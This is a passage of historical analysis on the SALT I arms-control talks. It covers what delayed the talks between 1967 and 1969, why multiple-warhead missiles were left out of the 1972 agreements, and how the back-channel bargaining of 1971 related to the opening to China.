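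Podvig's evidence makes the second possibility more likely. The Soviet review of 1969–70 had ruled out a national defense before Moscow showed interest in capital-only limits. Members of the Academy took part in that review, so Soviet scientists probably affected the outcome. But the government needed them mainly to judge whether the system could work, and Soviet engineers knew about their own failures without hearing of them from Americans.

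Kubbig's conclusion that American scientists brought about a "radical change" in the Soviet leadership's position is therefore too strong. Kraft and colleagues more carefully suggest that Pugwash arguably influenced the climate of opinion around governments and may have influenced their policies directly.

There is little sign that the scientists' talks changed the date of the agreements. The Soviet government did not agree to negotiate until 1968, more than four years after Udaipur, and the Vietnam War had interrupted both the scientists' and the diplomats' meetings. At most, the December meeting made it a little easier for Moscow to accept talks six months later, by showing a Soviet audience that the Americans were serious about limiting offensive weapons too.

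The talks are more likely to have affected what the two sides agreed to. They gave Soviet specialists several years to get used to the idea that limiting a defense could be in their interest, and let both sides explore questions about launchers, inspections and missile sites before anyone had to negotiate. Official talks would probably have dealt with the same issues, perhaps more slowly. Gell-Mann himself claimed only that the idea of avoiding large missile defenses around cities "caught hold a little bit in both governments", which is about as much as the evidence supports.

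## Vietnam, Czechoslovakia and Nixon's review: how far events moved the date

When the scientists met in Moscow in December 1967, the United States had been asking for official arms talks for a year. The talks did not open for almost two more years. During that time, the Vietnam War continued, the Soviet Union led an invasion of Czechoslovakia, and Nixon became president. The diplomatic record is detailed enough to estimate roughly how many months each of these delayed the talks.

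### From the first approach to the announcement

In December 1966 Dobrynin told Llewellyn Thompson, who was about to become ambassador in Moscow, that the Soviet Union was interested in limiting both offensive and defensive weapons. A Soviet message of 18 January 1967 linked the subject to general and complete disarmament, as many failed proposals had done. Thompson delivered Johnson's reply, a letter to Kosygin, on 27 January. According to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, he also handed over a statement accepting that the talks should cover both kinds of weapon. If so, Washington had conceded in writing that offensive weapons should be included two months before it described which ones it meant.

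Kosygin replied on 27 February that he was prepared to "continue the exchange of views", and Johnson announced this on 2 March. An American briefing to NATO that month, *NAC ABM Briefing MAR 1967* (1967), referred to talks that would "begin shortly", but Anderson (1967) reported in the New York Times article *Russians Agree to Missile Talks* that Western diplomats in Moscow thought Kosygin was still undecided. They had good reason to think so, because the day after Kosygin's letter Gromyko gave Thompson a statement accusing the United States of using "stability" as an excuse to preserve the existing balance.

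On 23 March Thompson proposed that the talks open in Moscow on 12 April. The Soviet government did not reply. If it had accepted, the American delegation would have arrived without an agreed position. When the Committee of Principals met on 14 March, General Wheeler wanted to preserve American superiority, McNamara doubted that anyone could define it, and the CIA and the Joint Chiefs still distrusted monitoring by satellite alone.

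Kosygin declined to name a date at Glassboro in June. Thompson asked again in September, when he gave Gromyko an advance copy of McNamara's speech on missile defense, and Johnson wrote again on 22 January 1968, but neither got a date. On 2 May Johnson wrote to suggest announcing the talks while the UN General Assembly was debating the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Kosygin took seven weeks to answer, but the two leaders then reached agreement within a week. In letters that the State Department lists as 21, 22 and 27 June, they agreed to announce the talks on 1 July, the day the treaty opened for signature.

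### Vietnam and the Soviet silence

More than fourteen months passed between the proposed opening of talks in April 1967 and Kosygin's acceptance in June 1968. Vietnam is the obvious explanation for the delay, and Soviet officials often gave it.

The Vietnam War had damaged relations. On 1 February 1965 the Soviet leaders invited Johnson to visit. Within days he ordered air strikes on North Vietnam while Kosygin was in Hanoi, and a crowd acting under official guidance attacked the American embassy in Moscow. By August Ambassador Foy Kohler was describing a Soviet "freeze" on relations, according to the State Department. In the Office of the Historian's *Record of Meeting* (1968), which covers a White House discussion that July, Johnson says his arms control efforts tapered off after the bombing began and revived at Glassboro.

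But American diplomats in Moscow called the freeze in relations "controlled" because the Soviet government made exceptions when it had enough to gain. During the Vietnam War it signed agreements on cultural exchanges and civil aviation, a treaty on outer space, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took years of close work with American negotiators. If Soviet leaders had wanted limits on missiles as much as they wanted to keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons, they could presumably have made another exception.

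Kosygin's conduct supports the same conclusion. A year after putting Vietnam and the Middle East first at Glassboro, he agreed to talks with neither conflict settled, although tension in the Middle East had eased and American envoys had begun meeting the North Vietnamese. The war probably made it easier for Moscow to put off a decision it did not yet want to make. Moscow had other reasons to wait, since its designers were still promising a national missile defense and its ICBM force was growing fast. An American commentary from July 1968, *Moscow Sees Nuclear Parity* (2016), argued that the Soviet general staff would never have approved the talks unless it felt strong enough to bargain. This was only an inference, but the force figures are consistent with it.

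The war also took up the time of the people who would have had to negotiate. At the July meeting Secretary of Defense Clark Clifford, McNamara's successor, worried that North Vietnam might attack while Johnson was with Kosygin, and the discussion kept returning to the peace negotiations. Yet this can't have caused much delay, because between April and August 1968, with the war at its height, American officials agreed on a negotiating position for the first time in almost two years of trying.

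### What Johnson expected Moscow to accept

The historian James Cameron puts more of the blame on Washington. In his account, *First Steps toward SALT, 1966–1969*, Johnson and McNamara were too optimistic that the Soviet Union would concede nuclear superiority to the United States rather than badly strain its economy in an arms race. They assumed that Soviet leaders put living standards ahead of other goals, as Americans thought a modernizing country should.

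Cameron sees the same outlook behind the bombing of North Vietnam. In both cases, the administration expected a poorer opponent to give way once the material cost became high enough. Johnson's policy of better relations with Moscow and his war in Asia are therefore less contradictory than they look. According to Cameron, when the Soviet Union did not concede, the White House could not agree to talks based on parity because it feared political damage at home.

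The first part of this argument is persuasive. American intelligence had reported in early 1964 that Khrushchev wanted to hold down military spending to help the civilian economy, so the expectation had some basis, but it persisted after he lost power. In July 1968 Johnson was still saying that the two countries could save $50 billion and complaining that Kosygin had "just got no sense at all". He seems not to have considered that Kosygin might think the missiles were worth the money.

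The argument about parity fits the dates less well. Johnson asked for talks every year from 1966 to 1968, and Moscow did not answer. In March 1967 he even instructed Thompson that an agreement should not "freeze an advantage to one or the other side". That September Kohler, by then back in Washington, drafted a proposal under which the United States would have cut its ICBMs to the Soviet number if Moscow had cut its submarine and medium-range missiles to 656 launchers. No one acted on the draft, and McNamara kept the word "superiority" in his speech that month although ACDA asked him to drop it. In April 1968 the Joint Chiefs still insisted that any agreement preserve an overall American lead in numbers. Fear of parity shaped what Washington would offer, and Soviet leaders may have guessed this, but it did not stop Washington from asking for a meeting.

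### Czechoslovakia

After the announcement of 1 July, Kosygin suggested starting the talks in a month to six weeks. Johnson wanted to open them himself, and his advisers discussed the idea on 29 July. The Soviet Union was then putting heavy pressure on Czechoslovakia's reformist government. Clifford warned that Soviet troops might march into the country on the day Johnson met Kosygin or the day after. Johnson agreed that nothing had to happen until the crisis passed, but he did not want to lose the opportunity after pressing for it for four years. He sent his letter to Moscow the next day.

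In his reply, *Text of letter from Chairman of the USSR Council of Minister*, Kosygin (1968) proposed that special delegations begin work in Geneva on 30 September and suggested announcing this on 22 August. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, apparently approved the text on 18 August, two days before the invasion of Czechoslovakia. Its members must have known the invasion was coming, so they either expected the talks to go ahead anyway or hoped that a fixed date would soften the American reaction.

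The Soviets had also invited Johnson to Leningrad for early October, and the White House planned to announce the summit on 21 August. On the evening of 20 August, Dobrynin told Johnson at the White House that troops were entering Czechoslovakia. At that moment Rusk was telling a Democratic Party committee that he expected "early and important talks" with the Soviet Union, according to *From Washington Post, Friday, 23 Aug 1968* (1968).

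Johnson postponed the announcement. According to a note in the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Union, January 1969–October 1970* (2006), Moscow never withdrew its proposal and Washington never formally answered it. The invasion thus delayed the talks because of how Americans reacted to it. The Joint Chiefs opposed even consulting the allies. Charles Bohlen, a leading State Department expert on the Soviet Union, thought a summit would look as if the United States condoned the occupation.

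Johnson soon tried again. On 16 September his national security adviser, Walt Rostow, gave Dobrynin four general principles for the talks, including stable deterrence based on limits on both offensive and defensive missiles. The Soviets accepted them with one added word and proposed three more, one of which called for "equal security". Clifford objected that "equal" might imply equal numbers, and Washington settled on the wording "security should be assured equally for both sides". It sent the text, which contained no numbers, to its allies on 13 January 1969, four months after Rostow presented the principles and a week before Johnson left office.

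Nixon's election in November made a summit harder to arrange. Nine days after the vote, Rostow (1968), *Information Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson*, reported that Moscow was "clearly ready to go—and eager". Clifford and Rusk wanted to proceed. Clifford predicted that it "could be a year" before a new team was ready, and it took almost exactly that long. The White House was considering a summit in Geneva on 16 and 17 December, but Moscow gave no firm answer. Nixon let the Soviets know that he seriously objected, and on 18 December Kissinger told a Soviet embassy official that a summit before the inauguration would only be "propaganda to embarrass the new Administration".

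### Nixon's review and linkage

On 20 January 1969, the day Nixon took office, a Soviet spokesman said at a press conference in Moscow that his government was ready to discuss limits on strategic weapons. Nixon waited almost five months before offering a date for talks.

The official reason for the delay was that Nixon needed time to study the subject. A briefing paper of 14 January, by Helmut Sonnenfeldt of Kissinger's staff, gave two reasons to wait. The new administration would want to assess the strategic balance for itself, and it had to consult its European allies, especially the West Germans, who worried about Soviet missiles aimed at them. This part of the paper does not make the talks depend on Vietnam.

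Nixon and Kissinger also held off on talks because they wanted progress on arms to depend on Soviet conduct elsewhere, an approach that became known as linkage. On 2 January Kissinger told Boris Sedov, a Soviet intelligence officer working as a diplomat, that Nixon wanted to see more progress in Vietnam and the Middle East before committing himself to talks. At a National Security Council meeting on 25 January, Nixon wanted Soviet help in changing Hanoi's policy and called arms talks "certainly the carrot". Four days later his aide Robert Ellsworth told the Soviet embassy that the president wanted political movement in many areas.

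The order in which Nixon took up these subjects suggests that he meant it. On 11 June, Dobrynin praised the administration to Kissinger for moving a step at a time. Kissinger (1969) reported in *Memorandum of Conversation with Ambassador Dobrynin* that the administration had started with the general atmosphere, moved on to the Middle East and then to some discussion of Vietnam, and only then offered arms talks. That same day Secretary of State Rogers told Dobrynin that the United States could start the talks on 30 or 31 July.

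Linkage had produced very little by then. The war went on, and "some discussion" was much less than the progress Kissinger had asked for in January. If the condition had been strict, Nixon would not have made the offer in June. The studies were also unfinished. The panel for judging how well the United States could monitor an agreement did not exist until July, and the Office of the Historian counts nine months of preparation before the talks began. The review alone could therefore account for most of Nixon's delay. Linkage may have added a few weeks or nothing, because it overlapped with the review and no document shows officials holding back a finished position to wait for Hanoi.

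Moscow was responsible for the rest of the delay. According to the State Department, Gerard Smith recalled that the Soviets "pounced" on Helsinki as the site, but that time then passed without a date. SALT I opened there on 17 November, three and a half months after the date Rogers had offered.

### Counting the months

The first firm date either government proposed for the talks was 12 April 1967, about 31 months before they opened in Helsinki. Those months divide as follows.

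| Period | Months | What held up the talks |
|---|---|---|
| 12 April 1967 to 27 June 1968 | 14.5 | Moscow would not set a date |
| 27 June to 30 September 1968 | 3 | Ordinary preparation |
| 30 September to 16 December 1968 | 2.5 | Washington's reaction to the invasion |
| 16 December 1968 to 20 January 1969 | 1 | The change of president |
| 20 January to 30 July 1969 | 6.5 | Nixon's review and linkage |
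| 30 July to 17 November 1969 | 3.5 | Moscow did not take up the July date |

The boundaries are partly a matter of judgment. In December 1968, for example, Moscow had also stopped answering, and Johnson's team might not have been ready in April 1967. But it is hard to dispute that Soviet hesitation took up the largest share, about 18 of the 31 months, most of it before the invasion and Nixon's election.

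Vietnam has no row of its own because it contributed to delays already counted in other rows. It was one of several reasons for the Soviet silence, and Nixon used linkage mainly over Vietnam. The war does not account for all 21 months in those two rows, and there is no good way to estimate its share.

The table also understates the invasion's effect in one respect. Without the invasion, delegations would probably have met in Geneva on 30 September 1968, thirteen and a half months before their actual meeting in Helsinki. But a new president would still have wanted his own review. If the talks had opened and Nixon had then suspended them for about six months, the two sides would have gained only about seven months of negotiating time.

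### A treaty before 1972?

Some of Johnson's advisers thought they had missed a great opportunity. The best test of this view is the position they would have taken to Geneva, which senior officials approved on 14 August and Johnson on the 27th, a week after the invasion. It resembled the final agreements more than one might expect.

| | American position, August 1968 | Agreements of May 1972 |
|---|---|---|
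| ICBM launchers | Freeze | Freeze |
| Missile submarines | Freeze | Ceilings, with room for Soviet growth |
| Medium-range missiles on land | Freeze | Not covered |
| Mobile missiles on land | Ban | Not covered |
| ABM launchers | Equal numbers, figure not decided | 200 each |
| ABM radars | Not decided | Detailed limits |
| Bombers and MIRVs | Not covered | Not covered |
| Monitoring | Own technical means, after trying for some inspection | Own technical means |

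Washington had thus already given up its demand for inspectors in factories and accepted equal numbers for missile defense. The paper asked for inspectors in only a few places, such as shipyards and the sites of the Tallinn system, a Soviet air defense network that some Americans suspected could stop missiles. Officials agreed not to let this request get in the way of a deal.

But Moscow would almost certainly have rejected the limits on offensive weapons. Even a freeze that let it finish the submarines under construction would have left it far behind in submarine launchers. Moscow would also have had to stop adding medium-range missiles while American bombers in Europe stayed outside the agreement. In April Foster had objected that the Soviets would see a freeze on land-based missiles alone as heavily favoring the United States. The Defense Department expected them to see the August plan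 as a threat to their ability to retaliate.

A summit could not have bridged this gap, and its planners did not expect it to. Clifford expected "long, difficult, exceedingly complex negotiations". Rusk imagined a first round of three or four weeks, after which each side would go home to study the other's position. Rostow wrote that the point of a late summit would be "the simple fact that initial positions have been exchanged", with any bargaining left to Nixon. He also hoped that once talks began, Moscow would show restraint over Berlin to avoid breaking them off. This was a sensible aim, but a meeting in Leningrad or Geneva would have produced a statement of principles the two governments had already mostly agreed on by letter.

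If the talks had opened on 30 September 1968, stopped for six months while Nixon's officials did their studies, and otherwise taken the 30 months that SALT I actually took, the signing would have come in October 1971. Even this is probably too early, because much of what made agreement possible did not depend on when the talks began. In 1968 Moscow had not yet given up on a national missile defense, and its ICBM force was far from complete. A Soviet delegation in Geneva would have had good reason to take its time, so the invasion and the review probably delayed the signing by a few months at most.

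These events may have harmed the terms of an agreement more than they delayed it. On 17 October 1968 ACDA's Adrian Fisher urged Rusk to recommend immediate talks. He warned that the next administration would need months to begin them, and that by then MIRV tests or mobile missiles on either side might keep them from succeeding. Rusk declined to pass this on to Johnson. The following July, with MIRV testing still under way, ACDA's new director proposed that both sides suspend it if Moscow started no new ICBMs or SLBMs, a proposal described in Wheeler (1969), *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Wheeler)*.

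## Why multiple-warhead missiles were left out

When SALT I opened in November 1969, the United States had been testing MIRVs for fifteen months, much as Fisher had feared. A freeze on launchers that doesn't limit warheads, like the one in the Interim Agreement, can leave both countries less safe even if neither builds another silo.

### What three warheads do to a launcher freeze

Suppose two countries have 1,000 missiles each, all in silos, and a warhead has a 70 percent chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. Two warheads both fail only 9 times in 100 (0.3 × 0.3), so sending two gives an attacker a 91 percent chance of destroying the silo.

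| | One warhead per missile | Three warheads per missile |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles the attacker fires | 1,000 | 667 |
| Silos under attack | 500 | 1,000 |
| Silos destroyed | 455 | 910 |
| Attacker's missiles left | 0 | 333 |
| Victim's missiles left | 545 | 90 |

If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker that fires its whole force still leaves the victim with more than half of its missiles. If each carries three, the attacker destroys nearly all of the victim's missiles and has a third of its own left. In both cases, each country starts with 1,000 launchers and so complies with the freeze.

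Each missile fired destroys 0.91 × m ÷ 2 enemy missiles, where m is the number of warheads it carries. Striking first gives the attacker an advantage when m exceeds about 2.2, because it then destroys more missiles than it fires. The advantage also depends on accuracy. If each warhead had only a 30 percent chance of success, an attacker with three warheads per missile would use 667 missiles to destroy 510. It would break even if each warhead had about a 42 percent chance.

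A real attack would go less smoothly than this example. The first explosion at a silo might destroy the second warhead on its way in, and a missile that failed at launch would deliver none of its warheads. The example also omits submarines and bombers, and the victim's 90 surviving missiles would carry 270 warheads, enough to ruin any country. But a government that expected to lose nine-tenths of its silos would be tempted to fire as soon as its radars showed an attack, and a false alarm could then start a war.

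### The tests and the moratorium debate

Johnson had authorized the American MIRV program in January 1965 to hedge against Soviet missile defenses and add warheads cheaply. The first flight test was on 16 August 1968, two days after senior officials approved a negotiating position that did not mention MIRVs. Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, finds that Johnson and Rusk seemed willing to support a ban but kept quiet because the military would have fought them. The delegation's instructions committed Washington only to considering any Soviet proposal to halt MIRVs. Garthoff later argued that Johnson and Rusk would have proposed a ban themselves if the invasion of Czechoslovakia had not stopped the talks.

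MIRV testing was still at an early stage when Nixon took office. By mid-June 1969 the Air Force had made seven test flights of Minuteman missiles with MIRVs and planned 21 more over the next year. In April, Senator Edward Brooke, a Massachusetts Republican, had urged Nixon to propose an immediate moratorium on tests. Kissinger advised against the proposal because it would limit the president's options. On 5 June, 45 members of Congress warned that once MIRV testing was complete and large-scale missile defenses were being built, "the nuclear genie will be out of the bottle".

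Inside the government, Gerard Smith of ACDA argued for a plan he called "Stop Where We Are". It would have frozen ICBM launchers and banned missile defenses, MIRVs and mobile ICBMs. He told the National Security Council that if an agreement left a weapon out, "you divert the arms race into the permitted channels". His agency estimated that by 1978 the Soviets could put eight warheads on each of 400 SS-9s. That would give them 3,200 warheads against 1,000 Minuteman silos, more than enough for the attack in the example above.

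Two of Kissinger's advisers, Helmut Sonnenfeldt and Lawrence Lynn, came to support Smith's plan. Laird conceded in June that a MIRV ban was in the American interest, then reversed himself in September, arguing that the United States could not monitor Soviet missile defenses well enough. The Joint Chiefs objected that "a moratorium implies trust", and they believed the Soviet Union had not earned it.

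Nixon sided with the Chiefs and forbade Smith to present the plan. In October he told Kissinger that MIRVs were the only issue on which he really wanted to stand firm. The delegation therefore went to Helsinki without authority to raise the subject or even to explore Soviet views on it. The Soviets didn't mention MIRVs either. Smith thought they might have been waiting for Congress and the public to force the Americans to raise the issue.

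### The last stage anyone could watch

Satellites could not count the warheads on a missile in its silo, but radars near a test range could track them during a test flight, when the upper part of the missile released them one after another, changing course between releases. Such tests were hard to avoid, because no general would rely on a warhead system that had never flown to defend the country.

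In March 1970 Ronald Spiers, head of the State Department's bureau of politico-military affairs, wrote in *Preferred Limitations in SALT* (Spiers, 1970) that the only way to check a ban on MIRV deployment alone was to inspect deployed missiles at random, which Moscow would almost certainly refuse. A workable ban had to cover flight tests as well. He wanted to include tests of clusters of warheads that could not be aimed separately, since work on those could lead to MIRVs, and of devices that help warheads get through defenses inside the atmosphere. He thought it would also help if both sides announced every permitted missile test in advance and used agreed ranges.

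Intelligence officials were guarded about monitoring of any kind. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting* from June 1969, Richard Helms, the director of central intelligence, said that clouds continuously covered more than half of the areas his agencies searched. Clouds would not have hidden a missile test from radar. Despite the clouds, Helms thought the United States could probably give timely warning of cheating large enough to change the strategic balance.

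A ban on MIRV tests is useful only if it comes before the tests are finished. After that, a government can build and install MIRVs where no satellite can see them. The United States had nearly reached this point by March 1970. Spiers wrote that the country could give up further tests and still confidently deploy MIRVs able to penetrate Soviet defenses. He noted that Moscow might not want a ban that kept it from catching up, but called this a problem of negotiation, not verification, "at least so far as we are concerned". For the Soviets it was also a problem of verification. Washington could watch for Soviet tests, but Moscow would have had to judge from American budgets, newspapers and congressional hearings whether the Americans were installing missiles they had already tested.

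### The offers of April 1970

In April 1970, as the delegations prepared to meet in Vienna, the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution by Brooke that called for the immediate suspension of deployment of "all offensive and defensive weapons". The Senate had split evenly over Safeguard eight months earlier, so at least 20 senators who had saved that program must have voted for Brooke's resolution. It had no legal force, which made it easy to support. Nixon could ignore it, but he could hardly send his delegation to Vienna with nothing to say about MIRVs.

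In *National Security Decision Memorandum 49*, Kissinger (1970) had ordered officials on 27 March to prepare four options. Three allowed MIRVs, while the fourth banned them and either limited missile defenses to the capitals or banned those too. Garthoff turned the options into 82 pages of detailed proposals in three days. Nixon first leaned toward the Pentagon's preferred option, which made large cuts in launchers but allowed MIRVs. Thompson, now on the delegation, told him in person that the Soviets would never scrap so many missiles they had just built.

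The delegation eventually presented two approaches. One would have cut launchers by 100 a year for seven years from the American level of 1,710. The other included a MIRV ban, and the Soviets responded by proposing their own ban.

| | American offer | Soviet offer |
|---|---|---|
| Flight tests | Banned | Allowed |
| Production | Allowed | Banned |
| Deployment | Banned | Banned |
| Inspectors on the other side's territory | Required | None |

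Each offer favored the side that made it. The American terms would have let the United States keep manufacturing a weapon it had almost finished testing, but barred the Soviet Union from starting tests of its own. The Soviet terms would have let Soviet engineers test until they caught up, but barred the United States from building the missiles it had developed. The United States would also have had no good way to check whether the Soviet Union was obeying the ban on production.

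On 6 May the Soviet delegation harshly criticized both American approaches. *Letter From the Chief of the Delegation* (Gerard Smith, 1970) described this to Nixon as mostly a standard ploy for that stage of the talks, sharpened by anger over the American attack on Cambodia. But the United States dropped MIRVs from its next proposal, and they were never again a central issue in the negotiation.

### Who prevented a ban

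Kieninger argues that Nixon and Kissinger designed the American offer to satisfy Congress and be unacceptable to Moscow. The evidence for this is good. Spiers had warned a month before the talks that the Soviets would almost certainly refuse the inspections the offer required, and Kissinger had already used a demand for inspectors against Smith's plan in 1969. *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), which Kissinger's office produced that May, blamed Moscow for the failure and described testing and deployment as "essentially the most verifiable activities". If that was true, the American ban hardly needed inspectors.

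The demand for inspectors was partly sincere. The Joint Chiefs had wanted on-site inspection of any MIRV test ban since March 1967, long before it could have served Nixon's purposes. The Pentagon also worried that the Soviets might secretly upgrade their anti-aircraft missiles to stop warheads, in which case the United States would need MIRVs to get through. Inspectors might have helped detect such an upgrade.

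An outside committee that advised Nixon on arms control looked into these worries and thought them exaggerated. John McCloy, a former assistant secretary of war, chaired it, and its members included General Lauris Norstad, a former NATO commander, and William Casey, who later ran the CIA. They told Nixon in June 1970 that inspectors would add very little confidence that the Soviets were observing a MIRV ban. By December they were complaining that the United States had still not offered a MIRV test ban that didn't require inspectors.

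The view that Moscow would not freeze a technology it lacked rests mainly on the Soviet counteroffer, which protected Soviet testing. Later events also support it. In May 1973 Kissinger proposed a freeze that would have left MIRVs on American ICBMs and kept them off Soviet ones, and Brezhnev flatly refused. But none of this shows how Moscow would have answered a more even offer in the summer of 1969. A mutual halt puts the lagging side at much less of a disadvantage when its rival has made seven test flights than when the rival has finished testing.

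As late as December 1970, McCloy's committee saw a way to find out whether the Soviets were serious. They had repeated their offer in Helsinki on 13 November, and they had not refused a test ban if it came with a production ban and required no inspectors. The committee suggested combining the two bans. During the talks, the United States would hold back its MIRVs and the Soviet Union would stop flight tests. Kissinger (1970) replied on 24 December that the Soviet delegation had been "extremely coy" and had given no sign that its offer was more than a formality. He may have been right, but a pause of a few months would have tested his view.

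The committee was in a hurry because recent flights of the SS-9 looked like the start of a real Soviet MIRV program, though it admitted that the evidence was inconclusive. In fact, the SS-9's warheads could not be aimed separately, and the Soviet Union did not test true MIRVs until 1973. There was more time to ban Soviet tests than the committee thought, though by then American testing was over.

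It is harder to say whether the military on both sides would have blocked a ban. The American Chiefs opposed one under two presidents, and Johnson and Rusk hid their own views to avoid a fight. Nixon agreed with the Chiefs, so their ability to stop a president who disagreed was never tested. There is very little evidence about the Soviet military. Garrity and Mahan report that Nixon believed Soviet generals were resisting arms control while civilians favored it, but he was guessing.

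Responsibility for leaving out MIRVs therefore depends on the period. In 1969 the White House was the main obstacle, because it wanted MIRVs and would not let its negotiators ask about them. From the summer of 1970, once the American tests were complete, Moscow had a strong reason of its own to refuse a test ban.

### The warheads that followed

The Air Force put its first Minuteman IIIs into silos in June 1970. (Kieninger dates the first deployment to 1971 or 1972, but the force tables show 1,900 American missile warheads on 1,710 launchers at the end of 1970.) Each Minuteman III carried three warheads, and the submarine-launched Poseidon usually carried ten. According to Kissinger's office, the program would increase the warheads on American ICBMs from about 1,100 to 2,100 without adding silos. In 1970 Spiers expected the whole American missile force to have more than 7,000 warheads by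 1976.

The Soviet Union began to deploy MIRVs on its ICBMs in 1974 and added about 500 warheads a year. Its missiles could each carry more warheads because they were much bigger; Spiers had put the payload of the largest at seven times that of Minuteman. By the mid-1980s the Soviets had roughly 6,400 warheads on about 1,400 ICBMs, while the United States had about 2,100 on a little over 1,000. Some American forecasts had put the Soviet figure as high as 14,000. The SS-18, which replaced the SS-9, carried up to ten warheads, so some 300 of these missiles could have sent three warheads against every American silo. The United States kept its lead in total warheads because it had so many on submarines and bombers, but it had lost the advantage in ICBMs that Nixon wanted to protect.

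Kissinger had begun to worry well before the first Soviet MIRVs were in their silos. In 1973, according to the State Department, he told Nixon that the "central and most difficult issue" in the next round of talks was whether to limit MIRVs. Kissinger, in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs*, listed three possible offers:

- The Soviets would get no MIRVs, and the United States would stop adding its own and give up the planned Trident submarine.
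- Neither side would put MIRVs on heavy ICBMs, and each could put them on an equal number of light ones.
- The Soviets would put no MIRVs on ICBMs but would keep their lead in launchers.

That August he privately told Schlesinger that the American position was "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward". He also warned that if both sides had equally good MIRVs, it would be "a first strike world again".

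In an unusual admission, Kissinger told reporters in December 1974 that he wished he had thought through the implications of a world with MIRVs more carefully in 1969 and 1970. Other officials had foreseen the problem, and ACDA's estimate of 3,200 Soviet warheads had reached him in a memo of 24 June 1969. He and Nixon had expected American technology to stay ahead for longer than it did.

### What the omission bought

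Nixon probably would not have signed a deal by 1972 if it had limited MIRVs. Kissinger's office described them as the only offensive program the United States had under way during the negotiations, and a selling point of the agreement was that it did not limit them. A MIRV ban would also have reduced the American lead in warheads, which offset the higher Soviet ceilings on launchers.

A different president might have given up MIRVs in exchange for limits on Soviet missiles. Smith told Kissinger in November 1969 that a suspension of MIRV tests was the only thing Moscow might consider a fair return for halting its missile construction. The two ICBM forces were almost equal in size at the end of that year. If Smith was right, a ban could have secured a freeze at those numbers, and the United States would not have needed a lead in warheads to offset a Soviet lead in missiles. No one proposed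 the trade to the Soviets, so his estimate is as untested as Kissinger's.

The order of events also made a ban harder to achieve. Spiers thought the United States could safely do without MIRVs if missile defenses stayed very small, but not if the Soviets built something like the full Safeguard program, with about 1,000 interceptors. The ABM Treaty's much lower limit removed much of the military case for MIRVs, but by then the United States had already deployed Minuteman III missiles carrying them.

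McCloy's committee warned in 1970 that a treaty allowing a manyfold increase in warheads could strike the public as "cynical and deceptive". SALT I failed to stop the competition in multiple warheads, which would have happened without the agreement, since the American program was seven years old when Nixon signed and the Soviets were already working on their own. Kieninger's claim that SALT I spurred the arms race therefore seems too strong.

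The 1972 limits arguably became more valuable once MIRVs arrived. When a heavy missile can carry ten warheads, a ban on 100 more heavy-missile silos prevents the addition of up to 1,000 warheads instead of 100. The limit on defenses also mattered more. In the example, the victim has 270 warheads left to retaliate with. Some would get past even 200 perfect interceptors, but none would get past 1,000. K. Wayne Smith reported in *Harold Brown on SALT* (1971) that Brown, a former Air Force secretary on the American delegation, still preferred an agreement on both offense and defense, although he expected missiles in silos to become more vulnerable under any agreement that then seemed feasible.

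The two governments eventually accepted the kind of inspection Nixon had demanded in 1970. Under the START treaty of 1991, inspectors could visit a missile base, choose a missile and count its warheads. A second treaty, signed in January 1993, would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles, but it never took effect.

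## China, the back channel and the final bargain of 1971 and 1972

In private meetings in the first half of 1971, Kissinger and Dobrynin shaped the bargain that left out MIRVs. During the same months, Nixon and Kissinger were secretly trying to open relations with China, once the Soviet Union's ally and by then its enemy. Under their policy, which became known as triangular diplomacy, the United States would try to be on better terms with both Moscow and Beijing than they were with each other, so that each had a reason to seek American favor.

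The most important Soviet concessions in SALT I came too early to have been prompted by bad news from China, though some others did follow such news. The timing therefore only partly supports the common explanation that the Sino-Soviet split gave Moscow a motive for an accord, since it did not want to face two hostile powers at once, and that Nixon's opening to Beijing then made Moscow hurry.

| Date | China | Arms talks |
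|---|---|---|
| March 1969 | Soviet and Chinese troops fight on the Ussuri River | Moscow has already said it is ready to talk |
| 9 January 1971 | | Kissinger offers an ABM treaty with a freeze on ICBMs |
| February 1971 | | Moscow agrees in principle |
| April 1971 | Beijing receives an American table-tennis team | Moscow accepts the outline of a joint commitment |
| 20 May 1971 | | Both governments announce the bargain |
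| July 1971 | Kissinger goes secretly to Beijing; Nixon then announces his own visit | Official talks resume in Helsinki |
| August 1971 | | Moscow invites Nixon to a summit |
| 12 October 1971 | | Both governments announce the summit |
| February 1972 | Nixon visits China | Submarine missiles still in dispute |
| April 1972 | | Brezhnev offers a limit on submarine missiles |
| 26 May 1972 | | Nixon and Brezhnev sign |

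The split between Moscow and Beijing began too early to explain much about the timing of the limits. The two were quarreling openly by the early 1960s, yet Moscow turned down Johnson's proposed freeze in 1964. The quarrel became far more dangerous in March 1969, when their armies fought over an island in the Ussuri River, but Moscow had already accepted arms talks by then. The United States proposed July 1969 for the talks, and Moscow let that date pass and did not settle on another until October. That delay lasted through the worst months of the border crisis, which suggests that fear of China did little to push Moscow toward Washington that summer.

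### The bargain of May 1971

William Hyland, who worked for Kissinger, recalled that in early January 1971 Kissinger thought relations with Moscow had reached a turning point. A passage from Hyland's memoirs in the Office of the Historian's *A Key Point in Our Relationship* describes Kissinger's plan to settle the long negotiation over West Berlin, break the deadlock in SALT, and meanwhile signal to China that Washington was ready for a significant move.

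On 9 January Kissinger took the arms offer to the Soviet embassy. The United States would sign a treaty on missile defenses alone if Moscow agreed to keep negotiating on offensive weapons and, meanwhile, to start no new land-based missiles. The American records differ on how long this freeze would last. In the State Department's full record of the meeting, it applies "during the period of these negotiations", while in a separate State Department extract it lasts until a formal agreement on offensive weapons. Kissinger hoped to settle the basic issues in February and have the agreements ready for a summit that autumn.

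Moscow agreed in principle on 4 and 10 February. The second occasion was a dinner at the Soviet embassy, which the State Department record describes as extremely cordial, although South Vietnamese troops had invaded Laos with American air support two days earlier. No American official had yet been to Beijing, and there was no announced visit for Moscow to react to.

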